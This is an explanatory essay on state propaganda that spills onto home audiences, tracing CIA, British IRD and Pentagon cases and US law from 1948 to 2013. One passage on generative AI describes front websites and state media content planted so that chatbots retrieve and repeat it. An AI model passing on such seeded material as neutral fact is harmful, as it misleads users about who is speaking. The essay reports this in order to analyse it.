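# State influence operations that reach unintended audiences, from the Cold War to generative AI

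## How influence operations reach people they were not meant for

An influence operation is an organised effort by a state to change what a chosen group believes or does. Governments aim most of these operations at foreigners, but the messages can spread beyond their intended audience. In the 1960s the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) worked to keep the socialist politician Salvador Allende out of power in Chile, partly by supplying anti-Allende propaganda to Chilean readers. Bernstein (1977), in *The CIA and the media*, reported that some of this material went out on the wire service from Santiago and often appeared in American publications. CIA officials insisted that they did not try to influence American newspapers, but Americans reading news from Chile could unknowingly be reading their own government's propaganda.

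The target audience is the group a sponsor wants to influence, and the home public is the people of the sponsor's own country. Armies choose target audiences formally. The US military calls its influence work psychological operations (PSYOP), though between 2010 and 2025 it used the term military information support operations (MISO). The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Information Support Operations*, the joint doctrine of 2014, defines MISO as planned operations that convey selected information to foreign audiences to influence their emotions, motives, reasoning and, ultimately, behaviour. The Department of War (the Pentagon's current name for itself) restored the older term in a memo of 2 December 2025, *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations*. The memo treats the two terms as interchangeable and keeps the limit to foreign audiences.

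Under the 2014 doctrine, the Secretary of Defense approves a programme that lists the objectives, the themes, the possible target audiences, the means of delivery and how far the United States will acknowledge the messages. Specialists study each audience, build a series of messages around one objective and one audience, send it up the chain of command for approval, deliver it and assess the result. The assessment criteria focus on whether the target audience did what the planners wanted, such as whether more fighters surrendered, and hardly cover the effects on anyone else.

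Public affairs is open official communication by a government or army, such as briefings and press statements, and it may address the home public. Public diplomacy is also open but is aimed at foreign publics, through cultural exchanges or broadcasters such as Voice of America. In principle, PSYOP officers persuade foreigners, while public affairs officers inform everyone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call PSYOP and public affairs separate and distinct but, in the same sentence, want them to "support and reinforce each other", so the separation applies more to the staffs than to their messages.

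"Propaganda" is harder to define. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) uses the word for spreading any idea or narrative meant to influence, which can include true statements and official press releases. The Pentagon once used it in a similarly neutral way. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD “Clarifies” Doctrine on Psychological Operations*, the 2010 doctrine reserved the word for what an adversary does, and the 2014 revision dropped the definition. Fry, writing in a NATO-linked journal, considers the US and NATO definitions problematic and argues that armies invite misrepresentation when they fail to explain openly what PSYOP are. The broad sense is more useful for comparing states because it can apply to any of them, not only to adversaries.

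### Open, vague and false sponsorship

Openly sponsored material, which older writing calls white propaganda, names its source, as Voice of America broadcasts do. Vaguely sponsored, or gray, material leaves its origin unclear. Propagandists use it because, according to American Foreign Relations' *Types of propaganda*, a target audience may accept a view from an unnamed source that it would reject in an official statement. Falsely sponsored, or black, material carries someone else's name, and according to the Media Manipulation Casebook, the name is often that of the group the propagandist wants to discredit.

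A sponsor can move from one category towards another by changing how it discloses its role. The Intercept (2026) compared archived versions of Pentagon-backed news websites that had once named US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, as their sponsor. After researchers drew attention to the sites in 2022, the surviving ones said only that they were "publicly funded from the budget of the United States Government". The new disclosure is true but much less informative, since that budget also pays for civilian work such as agricultural research.

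Attribution means establishing who runs or pays for an operation. The term also covers a sponsor's disclosure of its own role. US doctrine allows this disclosure at once, later, or not at all, depending on the approved programme.

Covert work hides the sponsor, while clandestine work hides the activity itself, though everyday speech tends to merge the two. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022) explains that US law defines covert action as trying to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while intending that the American role will not be apparent or publicly acknowledged. Anyone can read a planted newspaper article, but its sponsor is secret, so it fits this definition well. Propaganda can never be entirely clandestine, because somebody has to see the message, but the payments and the recruiting of writers can be. The statute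 also excludes "traditional military activities", so the military can run an operation that looks much like covert action under different rules for notifying Congress.

### Spillover, replay and redirection

Spillover is unplanned exposure of people outside the target audience, at home or in third countries. In late 2001 an American aircraft broadcast to Afghanistan for ten hours a day on short wave and AM. If people in Pakistan heard the broadcasts, that was spillover.

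Replay is spillover that occurs when an intermediary, such as a news outlet, repeats planted material without knowing its source. American newspapers did this with the CIA's Chilean stories. Replay tends to do more harm than a stray radio signal because the intermediary lends its own reputation to the message and removes any clues the original setting offered.

Redirection is the deliberate use of staff, methods or tools built for foreign audiences to reach the home public. It can be lawful and open, as when American PSYOP troops help a civilian agency spread safety messages after a natural disaster in the United States. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that troops doing this are not conducting MISO, and leave the themes and the approval of each message to the civilian agency. The Federation of American Scientists saw a "near contradiction" between this permission and a rule in the 2010 doctrine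 that PSYOP forces "will not target US citizens at any time". Presumably the two are compatible because informing people differs from targeting them. That distinction is clear when the message is a flood warning from a named civilian agency, but it weakens as messages move from instructions towards opinions.

Three questions are enough to classify almost any case: whom did the sponsor mean to reach, whom did the material reach, and who knew who the sponsor was? The CIA meant its Chilean stories for Chileans, but they also reached American newspaper readers, and hardly anyone outside the agency knew it was behind them. Government disaster messages are meant for Americans and reach Americans, and everyone knows who sends them. Both put government material in front of the American public, but only the Chilean stories are a scandal, because they were meant for a foreign audience and hardly any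 of their readers knew the source.

Intention is the hardest of these to establish because outsiders seldom see the plan for an operation. Dawson, Khan and Nartey (2025), in *Weaponising the mind*, assert that states frequently design influence operations to reach neutral countries and even domestic audiences. They cite older literature rather than a documented case, so their claim is weak evidence of how often this happens. But it is a useful caution that exposure a government calls accidental may have been planned.

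Knowledge of the sponsor is easier to observe, at least online. In *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, DiResta (2026) examined reactions on X to posts from a group of Pentagon-linked news sites. Some users clearly suspected propaganda, and one asked three times whether an Arabic-language site was "Zionist". Across the whole network of sites, DiResta found only one user who correctly identified American government funding. A site can therefore disclose its sponsor on an "About" page that few people open, while almost nobody in its audience knows who the sponsor is.

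### Why democracies object, and the reply

A democratic government holds power with the consent of voters, who can withdraw it only if they are able to judge the government for themselves. A government that secretly shapes their opinions influences that judgment, and so partly produces the consent it claims. This argument from consent is mainly an objection to secrecy. Ministers can argue openly for their policies because listeners know who is speaking and can discount what they hear. Readers of a planted article cannot do this because they don't know the government is behind it.

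The same issue arose in a recent American dispute that involved no foreign audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that, after a public row, the Pentagon and a social media influencer disclosed that the influencer was a special government employee of the department. The influencer had held a press credential there until June and said the job began in July. Critics complained that, without disclosure, followers had taken an employee for an independent voice.

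The Joint Chiefs of Staff open a chapter of their doctrine with an answer to democratic unease from the historian Philip Taylor. He called psychological warfare an "uneasy activity in democracies" and asked whether persuading an enemy to lay down a weapon is really worse than shooting the enemy in the head. This is a strong defence of dropping leaflets over a battlefield. It doesn't answer the argument from consent, because that argument concerns voters, and the alternative to persuading them is not killing them.

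American officials have argued for decades that some domestic exposure to messages aimed at foreigners is unavoidable. In a 1999 presidential directive, officials anticipated "backwash" into the United States from information meant for foreigners. In a 2003 plan, the Pentagon predicted that PSYOP messages would be "replayed to a much broader audience, including the American public". The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, published the plan in *Rumsfeld's Roadmap to Propaganda* (2006). Both predictions were surely right, and a government that had to guarantee no exposure at home could hardly speak to foreigners at all. The Pentagon's planners therefore fell back on an intent test, judging an operation by whom its sponsor meant to reach rather than whom it reached.

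The reply is enough to reject a demand for perfect containment, but it is a much weaker defense of hidden sponsorship and may even make that problem worse. Planners who expect their material to reach audiences at home, and who hide its sponsor from foreigners, are also choosing to hide it from some of their own voters. An honest label would avoid this, but official statements persuade less, and a local writer whose name appears beside an American sponsor may be in danger. People still disagree about how far a democracy should accept these drawbacks.

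Some would rely on legislative oversight instead. The Church Committee, the U.S. Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies that reported in 1976, examined businesses the CIA secretly owned. It counted among them Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty, which broadcast into the Soviet bloc. The committee asked whether "a free and open society" could tolerate this mixture of government and private roles, and concluded that it could if Congress supervised it. Voters would then consent through representatives who know the secret. This is a real check on abuse, but it still gives readers and listeners no means of discounting the message.

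The argument from consent applies mainly to a government's own public, and much less to the foreigners it sets out to persuade. In Chile, the CIA was interfering with people's choice of their own government. That is a serious objection, but it concerns interference between states, and it would hold even if no American had seen the stories.

### Generative AI and chatbots

Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request. A large language model (LLM) is a generative system trained on large amounts of text, and it underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. In an influence operation, those steps might include writing posts, publishing them and answering replies.

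Retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up web pages and uses them in its answer, opens a new path for replay. Text that a sponsor posts for readers in one country can appear in an answer to someone in another who never visited the site. A speaker at a Washington think tank's event, transcribed in FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), described tests in which about one in five queries to chatbots returned citations of Russian state media. The share rose as the wording of the queries became more slanted. Users can tell that a claim came from state media if they check the citation and recognise the outlet, but front websites hide that connection. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* quotes a contract, paid for by the Israeli government, for websites and other content intended to influence how chatbots frame their answers.

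### A record that favours the open

American cases dominate the public record partly because the press, congressional committees and the Freedom of Information Act brought them to light. Without these, most of the documents behind them would still be secret. On 22 December 1974 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had spied on American citizens. The National Security Archive's *Church Committee Faced White House Attempts to Curb CIA Probe* recounts that an investigation became inevitable within days. DeVine traces how this led to the Senate and House inquiries of 1975 and then to the permanent intelligence committees. The Pentagon plan of 2003 became public because researchers requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

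In a closed state, propaganda meant for foreigners may reach the home public without anyone noticing. Dawson and colleagues describe how, during the Second World War, Soviet censors controlled what citizens read at home while Soviet broadcasts invoked revered figures from German history to divide the enemy. Where the state already censors domestic news, propaganda that drifts back from abroad breaks no promise, and nobody has much reason to expose it. The number of known cases therefore does not show which states behave worse. Every country's list omits undiscovered operations, and for some countries those may be nearly all of them.

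## Covert propaganda and the first laws against its return home, 1948 to 1991

In 1945 the State Department took over Voice of America, until then a wartime broadcaster. It ran the station on temporary funds while Congress argued over whether the government should be in the news business. In 1947 Soviet propaganda against the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, led many of the doubters to support the broadcasts. President Truman signed a law permanently authorising them on 27 January 1948.

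The U.S. *Smith-Mundt Act* (1948) authorised the Secretary of State to prepare information about the United States and disseminate it "abroad" through the press, radio, films and information centres. It also set up exchanges of students and teachers. American journalists could examine any press release or radio script in English at the State Department, and members of Congress could have the material on request. Congress told the department to cut back wherever private media already did the job adequately, and required the FBI to investigate everyone who worked on the programme. No clause explicitly barred the department from releasing its material at home, and people still dispute whether the Act implied such a ban.

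### Two readings of the 1948 Act

Armstrong argues in *Rethinking Smith-Mundt* (2008) that Congress did not limit domestic release to protect Americans from propaganda. He describes the limit as partly a "non-compete agreement" with private media, which feared a government-funded rival. The Associated Press stopped selling news to the State Department in January 1946, and United Press soon did the same. The limit also reflected distrust of the department, which one congressman called "chock full of Reds". Congress was willing to let Americans learn what their government was telling foreigners, as long as they learned it from private newspapers and broadcasters.

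*Background on the Smith-Mundt “Firewall”*, a post on Armstrong's blog MountainRunner, goes further and denies that the Act contained any barrier. It says the State Department itself asked for the word "abroad" because its existing authority covered only the American republics, the Philippines and Liberia, so the word extended the department's reach rather than restricting it. This is hard to reconcile with the 2008 essay, in which Armstrong calls the same part of the Act a "prohibition against domestic dissemination" and disputes only its purpose.

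*Apple Pie Propaganda* (Sager, 2015), a law review article, takes the opposing view that the Act had no explicit ban on domestic distribution but imposed one in effect. Sager argues that Congress would have had no reason to specify who could see the material if the department could send it to anyone, and that a Congress that suspected the department of Communist sympathies was unlikely to have let it address the American public freely. Sager also cites a film about President Kennedy made by the United States Information Agency (USIA), which took over the broadcasts and publications in 1953. In 1965 Congress passed a special resolution so that Americans could see the film, and declared that this set no precedent. The Cold War Radio Museum also holds that the Act had no explicit ban but in effect kept Voice of America from distributing its news directly in the United States.

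The Kennedy resolution is good evidence of how Congress understood the law in 1965, but weaker evidence of what legislators meant in 1948. The distrust of the State Department fits both readings. Armstrong's evidence for a bargain with the press is thin, since by his own account most of the large newspapers and broadcasters supported the bill. But his main point is persuasive, because legislators who wanted to keep the content from Americans would not have invited reporters to read the scripts. Most likely, the 1948 Act did not authorise the department to distribute the material at home, but left everyone else free to pass it on.

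### The amendments of 1972 and 1985

That freedom ended after a dispute over one film. In 1972 Senator James Buckley of New York wanted to show *Czechoslovakia 1968*, a USIA production, on television in his state. Senator J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, objected that the agency could address only foreigners. Richard Kleindienst, the acting attorney general, sided with Buckley because the Act let members of Congress have the material, though he admitted that the question was not "altogether free from doubt". As Sager recounts, Fulbright's committee said this distorted what Congress had intended and proposed a blanket prohibition.

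Under the resulting amendment, USIA material "shall not be disseminated within the United States". Journalists, scholars and members of Congress could still see it, but "for examination only". Armstrong calls the amendment a personal vendetta by Fulbright, who wanted to close the agency and had said that the government's foreign radio stations belonged in "the graveyard of Cold War relics". Armstrong may be right about Fulbright's motives, but Congress passed the amendment, which made the ban explicit.

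In 1985 Senator Edward Zorinsky of Nebraska persuaded Congress to also bar USIA from spending money "to influence public opinion in the United States" and from distributing its programme material there. According to MountainRunner, a federal court then held that the agency's material was exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. People who gained access could read a script but not copy it or take notes. Zorinsky defended the rule as protection for taxpayers, but it also made it harder for them to check what their government was telling people abroad. In 1990 Congress allowed the National Archives to release material once it was twelve years old, and in 2013 it lifted most of the ban.

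All these rules applied to the State Department and USIA, whose best-known product, Voice of America, named its sponsor. They did not apply to the CIA, which concealed its role.

### How CIA propaganda came home

The CIA valued books above all other propaganda. In 1961 the chief of its Covert Action Staff wrote that a single book could change a reader's attitude more than any other medium. The agency could subsidise a foreign publisher or bookseller without revealing American influence, or deal directly with an author. Officers who dealt with an author explained what they wanted, supplied material, paid for the writer's time and checked the manuscript at every stage. The U.S. Senate's Church Committee found that the CIA had produced, subsidised or sponsored well over a thousand books by the end of 1967, more than 200 of them in that year alone. About a quarter were in English. Usually the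 author did not know about the subsidy.

The CIA's English-language books reached American readers through ordinary commerce. Two CIA divisions developed a book about a student from a poor country who had studied in a communist country, and the European branch of an American publisher published it. Two major American magazines then printed condensed versions, and the CIA recorded a "high impact" in the United States. Eric Sevareid, a CBS commentator, reviewed the book and suggested that "our propaganda services" flood foreign university towns with it, evidently unaware that they had produced it. The CIA also produced *The Penkovskiy Papers*, which appeared in the United States in 1965. Its writers knew they were working for the agency and drew on real case files. The agency sold the rights through a trust fund to hide the government's interest from the publisher.

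Some of this exposure was deliberate. According to CIA records for 1967, certain books about China "circulate principally in the U.S. as a prelude to later distribution abroad". The agency wanted a good reception at home to help sales overseas. In at least one case, a writer under contract to the CIA reviewed a CIA book in the *New York Times*. E. Howard Hunt, who had handled the agency's contacts with American publishers, testified that the CIA's review board justified such projects on the grounds that their ultimate target was foreign. He thought the extent of the books' impact abroad was "highly arguable".

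The CIA owned two news services in Europe, and more than thirty American newspapers subscribed to the larger one. To limit the damage, the agency told a senior official at each major American daily that it controlled the services. This let the officials discount the services' reports but gave their readers no way to do so.

Planted articles could reach American readers without an American subscriber, because international wire services could pick them up from foreign newspapers. During the Chilean election of 1970, CIA stations across Latin America placed stories against Salvador Allende in the local press. A cable summary of 25 September listed the cities where "continued replay" of the material had been reported, and noted that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* had also carried items. It presented this as part of the campaign's good coverage. The U.S. Senate committee thought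 such fallout was most serious where few reporters were on the scene, because coverage around the world then reflected the propaganda in the local press.

The clearest evidence of an effect on American politics concerns Vietnam. The CIA gave a Vietnamese institution $170,000 a year in 1974 and 1975 for its publications, including a magazine. The Vietnamese embassy in Washington sent the magazine to the office of every senator and representative, and some members quoted it in debates on American involvement in the war. According to its own records, the CIA had not intended to direct propaganda at the United States.

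The committee's other figures measure what the CIA produced and placed, not how many Americans read it or changed their minds. They also depend on the CIA's own records, and the agency withheld many titles and authors of books published after 1967. The findings show that replay was routine and that officers knew about it, but not how much it affected American opinion overall.

### "Inevitable and consequently permissible"

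In 1967 the press revealed that the CIA had been secretly funding the American National Student Association. A committee under Nicholas Katzenbach called for an end to covert funding of American educational and voluntary organisations, and President Johnson adopted its recommendations. Desmond FitzGerald, who ran the CIA's covert operations, then ordered that the agency should "under no circumstances" publish books, magazines or newspapers in the United States. It later published about 250 books abroad, most in foreign languages.

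FitzGerald's order also said that fallout in the United States from a foreign publication with CIA support was "inevitable and consequently permissible". A former senior official made a similar case to the U.S. Senate committee. He said that in the nineteenth century British intelligence could plant an outrageous story in a local paper and be fairly sure that nobody elsewhere would hear of it. Intelligence services could no longer count on that, but he thought the United States "would be fools" to give up such a useful tool.

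They were right that nobody could completely shield the American public from stories planted abroad. But FitzGerald's "consequently" does not follow. If planting stories abroad inevitably misleads people at home, someone has to decide whether the benefit outweighs that harm. FitzGerald skipped that decision in his wording. Some of the fallout was also avoidable. The CIA could have kept its China books out of American shops until they had appeared overseas, or refused to pay for a magazine that an embassy was mailing to Congress.

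The CIA recognised that fallout could do harm, and it took precautions against deceiving its own government. Its rules required the operations staff to warn the agency's analysts if black propaganda, which is attributed to a false source, might influence senior American officials or intelligence estimates. The agency also coordinated regularly with the State Department's intelligence bureau. It had no comparable arrangement for Congress or the public, and perhaps none was possible, since a public warning would have exposed the operation.

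William Colby, the CIA's director, set a much stricter rule in 1973. The agency would undertake "no activity in which there is a risk of influencing domestic public opinion", directly or indirectly. Applied literally, this rule would have ended most propaganda in English and probably the planting of any newsworthy story. The CIA did not apply it literally, since it continued to fund the Vietnamese publications in 1974 and 1975.

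In February 1976 George Bush, the new director of the CIA, ended paid and contractual relationships with journalists accredited to American news organisations. The agency then had covert relationships with about 50 American journalists or employees of American media companies. Fewer than half of these would end under the new rule, because it did not cover freelance writers or unaccredited staff. The rule also left in place a network of several hundred foreigners who supplied intelligence and sometimes placed propaganda. It therefore protected the independence of the American press more than it protected American readers, who could still come across stories planted through foreign outlets.

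The committee wanted Congress to write the limits into law. One of its recommendations was that the CIA should not subsidise any book, article, film or broadcast for distribution in the United States "unless publicly attributed to the CIA", or arrange such distribution indirectly. Congress never enacted it. An attribution rule is easier for outsiders to check than a rule about aims, because they can look for the label instead of having to establish what officers intended.

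### Britain's Information Research Department

Britain ran a comparable programme in its Foreign Office. Clement Attlee's Labour government set up the Information Research Department (IRD) in 1948 to counter Soviet propaganda and paid for part of it from the secret budget that also funded the intelligence services.

IRD staff wrote briefing papers for foreign audiences about life under communism, usually accurate but selective. British embassies passed them to local politicians, editors and trade unionists, who could use the contents but not name the source. The department also supported foreign editions of suitable books, including George Orwell's *Animal Farm*, and commissioned short books on world affairs from commercial publishers. Some of these were also sold in British bookshops, so the IRD's propaganda reached readers at home, as the CIA's did.

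The IRD's domestic work was different because it targeted British people. The department supplied unattributed briefings to British journalists, members of Parliament and trade union officials, partly to weaken communists in the unions. In the early 1970s it helped Edward Heath's government make the case for joining the European Communities, and one of its officers worked with the army's information staff in Northern Ireland. This was redirection, since a department built to influence foreigners was using the same methods at home.

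Britain had no equivalent of the Smith-Mundt amendments, so the division between foreign and domestic work depended on the judgment of ministers and officials, who could change it without telling anyone. The American rules had many gaps, but they gave investigators a standard for judging conduct. David Owen, the foreign secretary, closed the IRD in 1977, and the public learned about it from the *Guardian* in January 1978.

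### The Office of Public Diplomacy

The Reagan administration wanted Congress to fund the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. In 1983 it created the Office of Public Diplomacy for Latin America and the Caribbean inside the State Department to win support from the public and Congress. The office did most of its work openly but some of it covertly.

On 11 March 1985 the *Wall Street Journal* published "Nicaragua is Armed for Trouble", an opinion article by John Guilmartin of Rice University. The newspaper described him as a history professor and former air force officer, but did not mention that he was a paid consultant to the office, whose staff had worked extensively on the article. Two days later the office reported the article to the White House communications director as one of five "white propaganda" operations, misusing a term for propaganda that names its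 source. It said of the article, "Officially, this office had no role in its preparation."

The same memo described two more articles that a consultant was writing for Nicaraguan opposition leaders to sign, one for the *Washington Post* and one for the *New York Times*. According to the memo, the office was also using a "cut-out" (apparently an intermediary meant to hide the government's role) to arrange an opposition leader's visits to news organisations.

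Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), investigated at the request of members of Congress. GAO's *B-229069* (1987) concluded that the office had engaged in "prohibited, covert propaganda". This violated a clause in the State Department's annual funding law that bars spending on propaganda without authorisation from Congress. The auditors asked whether the material misled people about its origin, a test they had used the year before on editorials that the Small Business Administration wrote for newspapers to print as their own. The test didn't depend on whether the articles were false, so the Guilmartin piece could have been accurate in every detail and still have broken the law.

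GAO cleared the office on a separate charge of unlawful lobbying. The office had worked closely with Citizens for America, which organised letters and calls to Congress in support of the Contras, but the only document GAO could find that the office had given the group was a copy of public testimony by the Secretary of State. GAO could not say how much money the office had spent on covert propaganda, because the files did not separate that work from routine work. It recommended no recovery of funds and asked the State Department to prevent further violations.

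These articles were aimed at American readers, so they could not be defended, as the CIA defended its foreign placements, as unavoidable fallout from work abroad.

### The covert action ban of 1991

The next law resulted from a scandal that also involved the Contras. Officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund the rebels. Congress responded in 1991 by defining covert action in statute for the first time and tightening the rules for approving and reporting it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action* (2009). The old requirement for presidential approval had applied only to the CIA, but the Senate Intelligence Committee explained that the new one covered every part of the government. The President had to approve each operation in a written "finding", which could not apply retroactively, and inform the intelligence committees.

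The law also prohibits any covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". The wording comes from a 1981 executive order, in which President Reagan used it to define what covert action could not include. The provision was first at 50 USC 413b and is now at 50 USC 3093.

This is an intent test, and it clearly forbids the CIA from secretly commissioning an article to turn American readers against a foreign government. The China books would probably fail as well, since the agency sought favourable attention in the United States, even if only to serve an aim abroad. But an officer who, like Hunt's review board, counted only the ultimate target might still have approved them.

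The Chilean stories of 1970 are a harder case. The CIA expected American newspapers to pick them up, but expecting a result is not the same as intending it, and the campaign's stated purpose lay in Chile. On the usual meaning of "intended", the ban would not have stopped the campaign. A prosecutor or senator might reply that officers who listed the *New York Times* among their successes had come to want American coverage, whatever they wanted at first. The statute has no test for settling such a case, and it does not require planners to estimate exposure at home or to correct a story that Americans have come to believe. In practice, the people best placed to judge the intention are those who planned the operation and the few members of Congress who learn of it in secret. Colby's rule against even a risk of influence would have prohibited much more, but it would have been very difficult to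 obey.

The 1991 ban also depends on what counts as covert action. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991* (1991), the report in which negotiators from both chambers explained the final text, says that the definition does not cover influence work that the government acknowledges as its own, even if it conceals the specific objectives. The definition also excludes "traditional military activities", by which the negotiators meant operations under a military commander, before or during hostilities in which the overall American role is apparent or will be acknowledged. The sponsorship of a particular activity within such an operation may stay hidden. An army unit that conceals its authorship of a broadcast during an acknowledged war is therefore not conducting covert action, and the ban does not apply to it.

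## Propaganda in the Iraq war and the end of the ban on domestic release, 2001 to 2013

The exemption for military activities mattered more after 11 September 2001, when the Pentagon moved into influence work that civilian agencies had usually led. American officials feared that the bombing of Afghanistan was reducing support for the United States in Muslim countries. In November 2001 the Pentagon opened a small Office of Strategic Influence under Douglas Feith, the under secretary of defense for policy.

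### The Office of Strategic Influence

Few people had heard of the office until Dao and Schmitt (2002) reported in *Pentagon Readies Efforts to Sway Sentiment Abroad* (*New York Times*, 19 February) that the Pentagon was planning to supply foreign news organisations with stories, "possibly even false ones". One proposal was to place the stories through outside companies with no obvious tie to the Pentagon, and another was to email foreign journalists and leaders from a commercial address instead of a military one. The office had about 15 staff under Brigadier General Simon Worden. It also had help from the Rendon Group, a consulting firm that had worked for the CIA and now received about $100,000 a month from the Pentagon.

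Some of the strongest objections came from inside the Pentagon, where critics warned that American news organisations might repeat a false story planted with Reuters or Agence France-Presse, as they had repeated CIA material during the Cold War. The critics also disliked putting deception and public affairs under one office, because press officers can't do their jobs if reporters don't believe them.

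At a briefing on 21 February 2002, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld denied any plan to give misleading information to "domestic or foreign audiences" (Department of Defense, *Defense Department News Briefing*, 2002). Five days later he announced that Feith was closing the office, which had never had an approved charter. Rumsfeld blamed inaccurate reporting, but he also conceded that he could not say what the office's staff had discussed, according to the Department of Defense transcript.

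The evidence that the office meant to plant lies is thin. Dao and Schmitt relied on unnamed officials describing proposals that nobody had approved. The contrary account in Jordan's National War College paper, *The Demise of the Office of Strategic Influence* (2004), relied mainly on Worden and a former member of his staff, who had reputations to defend. Worden insisted that none of the plans involved misinformation. One he described would have used satellite radio to support schools in a remote province of Pakistan. Perhaps someone suggested false stories, but there is no sign that the office planted any.

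Jordan put much of the blame for the closure on rivalry within the Pentagon. Worden settled objections from the lawyers and the comptroller, but the public affairs office remained opposed. The former staff member believed that an opponent had leaked the plans just as Worden's office seemed about to win approval.

The closure changed little. Rumsfeld told reporters at the time that the appropriate work would continue in "a different office". In remarks published by the Department of Defense (2002) that November, he recalled telling the critics, "You can have the name, but I'm gonna keep doing every single thing". He said this meant truthful leaflets and broadcasts. But the dispute ended without a rule on what the military could plant abroad or what it should do if the material reached Americans.

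### The 2003 Roadmap and the intent test

On 30 October 2003, Rumsfeld signed the Department of Defense's *Information Operations Roadmap* (2003). This secret plan grouped PSYOP with electronic warfare, military deception, operations security and computer network operations, and aimed to make them a core military skill. PSYOP troops were to produce messages faster, to a commercial standard, and send them by satellite television, mobile phone and internet. Regional commanders would approve most messages, while officials in Washington would still approve those with substantial political or strategic content.

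The planners wrote that information meant for foreigners "increasingly is consumed by our domestic audience and vice-versa". They expected news media to replay almost any PSYOP message, with the possible exception of one sent to a single decision-maker. They therefore wrote that the distinction between foreign and domestic audiences "becomes more a question of USG [US government] intent rather than information dissemination practices".

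The planners also wrote that the likelihood of replay called for "specific boundaries", and listed three: PSYOP should concentrate on military operations where an adversary is present, PSYOP forces could also support public diplomacy, and public affairs staff should do more to reach selected foreign media. None of these would reduce the amount of material reaching Americans, and the last two would probably increase it. The National Security Archive complained that the plan called for boundaries but set no actual limits. The complaint is fair regarding exposure, although the planners did restate an existing ban on targeting Americans.

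If the rule depended on who saw a message rather than on intent, any foreign editor or satellite channel could put an American commander in breach by repeating it. Commanders cannot control who repeats a message, but they can control its intended audience, language and channel. They can also apply the intent test before a message goes out, while they can still change it.

But the intent test also permits exposure that planners foresee and could easily reduce. Under the law of war, an attack on a military target is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, even if nobody intends that harm, so commanders have to estimate it beforehand. The Roadmap did not require a similar estimate for messages, or require anyone to correct a misleading story that had reached the United States. A leaflet telling Afghans that food packages are safe does no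 harm if it appears on American television, but an exaggerated account of an enemy could affect whether voters support a war. The intent test permits both as long as the planners meant them for foreigners.

Intentions are also hard for outsiders to check. An article on the progressive news site Common Dreams described a January 2009 conference on the Smith-Mundt Act, where James Glassman, the State Department's departing head of public diplomacy, proposed that "intent should be our guide". The political scientist Marc Lynch objected that government lawyers cannot know what is in people's minds, and that intentions are often mixed.

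The same article recounts how the Bush administration used intent to defend material made for Americans. Federal agencies had produced video reports that television stations broadcast as their own news. GAO repeatedly ruled that these were illegal covert propaganda unless viewers could tell who had made them. The administration replied that reports could lawfully hide their source if the aim was to inform rather than persuade. This rule is much weaker than the Roadmap's, because almost any official can sincerely claim to be informing people, whereas an officer can at least show that a leaflet was meant for Afghans by pointing out that it is in Pashto.

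### Zarqawi and the "home audience"

In 2004 the American command in Iraq began a campaign to publicise Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a Jordanian militant whose group became al-Qaeda in Iraq. Ricks (2006) described the campaign in a *Washington Post* article, *Military Plays Up Role of Zarqawi*, using internal documents and interviews with officers. The planners wanted to divide the insurgency by presenting its violence as the work of a foreigner or, in the words of one briefing, to "Villainize Zarqawi/leverage xenophobia response". Troops spread the message through leaflets, radio, television and the internet.

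The campaign was meant mainly for Iraqis, and an officer told Ricks that the material his side supplied was all in Arabic. But a slide in a briefing prepared for General George Casey, the American commander in Iraq, listed the "home audience" among six major targets of American communications in the war. On its own, the slide is weak evidence that the Zarqawi campaign was directed at Americans, because it did not say so and covered communications in general, which include ordinary press conferences.

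Another slide in the same briefing, harder to explain away, recorded a "selective leak" about Zarqawi to Dexter Filkins, a *New York Times* reporter in Baghdad. On 9 February 2004 the newspaper ran a front-page article by Filkins about a letter, supposedly by Zarqawi, that boasted of suicide attacks. Filkins told Ricks that nobody had mentioned a PSYOP campaign, but that the military had obviously released the letter because publication suited it. He had doubted that the letter was authentic and had tried to check it with officials outside the military. Brigadier General Mark Kimmitt, then the military's chief spokesman in Iraq, denied any manipulation and said, "we gave him a good scoop".

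The campaign therefore reached Americans in two ways. Some of the publicity spread from Iraq to the United States, which is spillover. Colonel James Treadwell, a former commander of the PSYOP unit in Iraq, called this "bleed-over" and thought some of it was unavoidable. The leak went straight to an American newspaper. If it was part of the PSYOP programme, it was redirection. If Kimmitt's press staff arranged it independently, it was an ordinary leak that PSYOP planners later counted as a success. The documents do not show which it was, partly because press work and PSYOP overlapped so much. Kimmitt coordinated public affairs, information operations and PSYOP in Iraq, though he said he did not run the PSYOP.

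Readers of the *New York Times* could see that American officials were vouching for the letter, but not that the same command was running a campaign to make its supposed author famous.

Whether the campaign misled anyone depends on how important Zarqawi was. Colonel Derek Harvey, a senior intelligence officer, told an Army meeting in 2005 that foreign fighters were a very small part of the insurgency and that the military's own focus on Zarqawi had made him "more important than he really is, in some ways". American commanders had earlier described their enemies as mostly Iraqi in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Casts Fugitive as a Super-Villain*, and some called the extent of Zarqawi's role a gray area.

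The military answered Ricks on the day his article appeared. Smith (2006), in *Zarqawi, al Qaeda Threaten Iraq, Military Spokesman Says*, reported for the Pentagon's press service that Major General Rick Lynch had dismissed the article as untrue. Lynch said that the foreign fighters Zarqawi recruited might be a small part of the insurgency but carried out more than 90 per cent of suicide attacks in Iraq. This is compatible with what Harvey said, because a small group can carry out most of the suicide bombings while Iraqi insurgents do most of the fighting. In the quoted statement, Lynch defended the claim that Zarqawi was dangerous but did not address the home audience or the leak.

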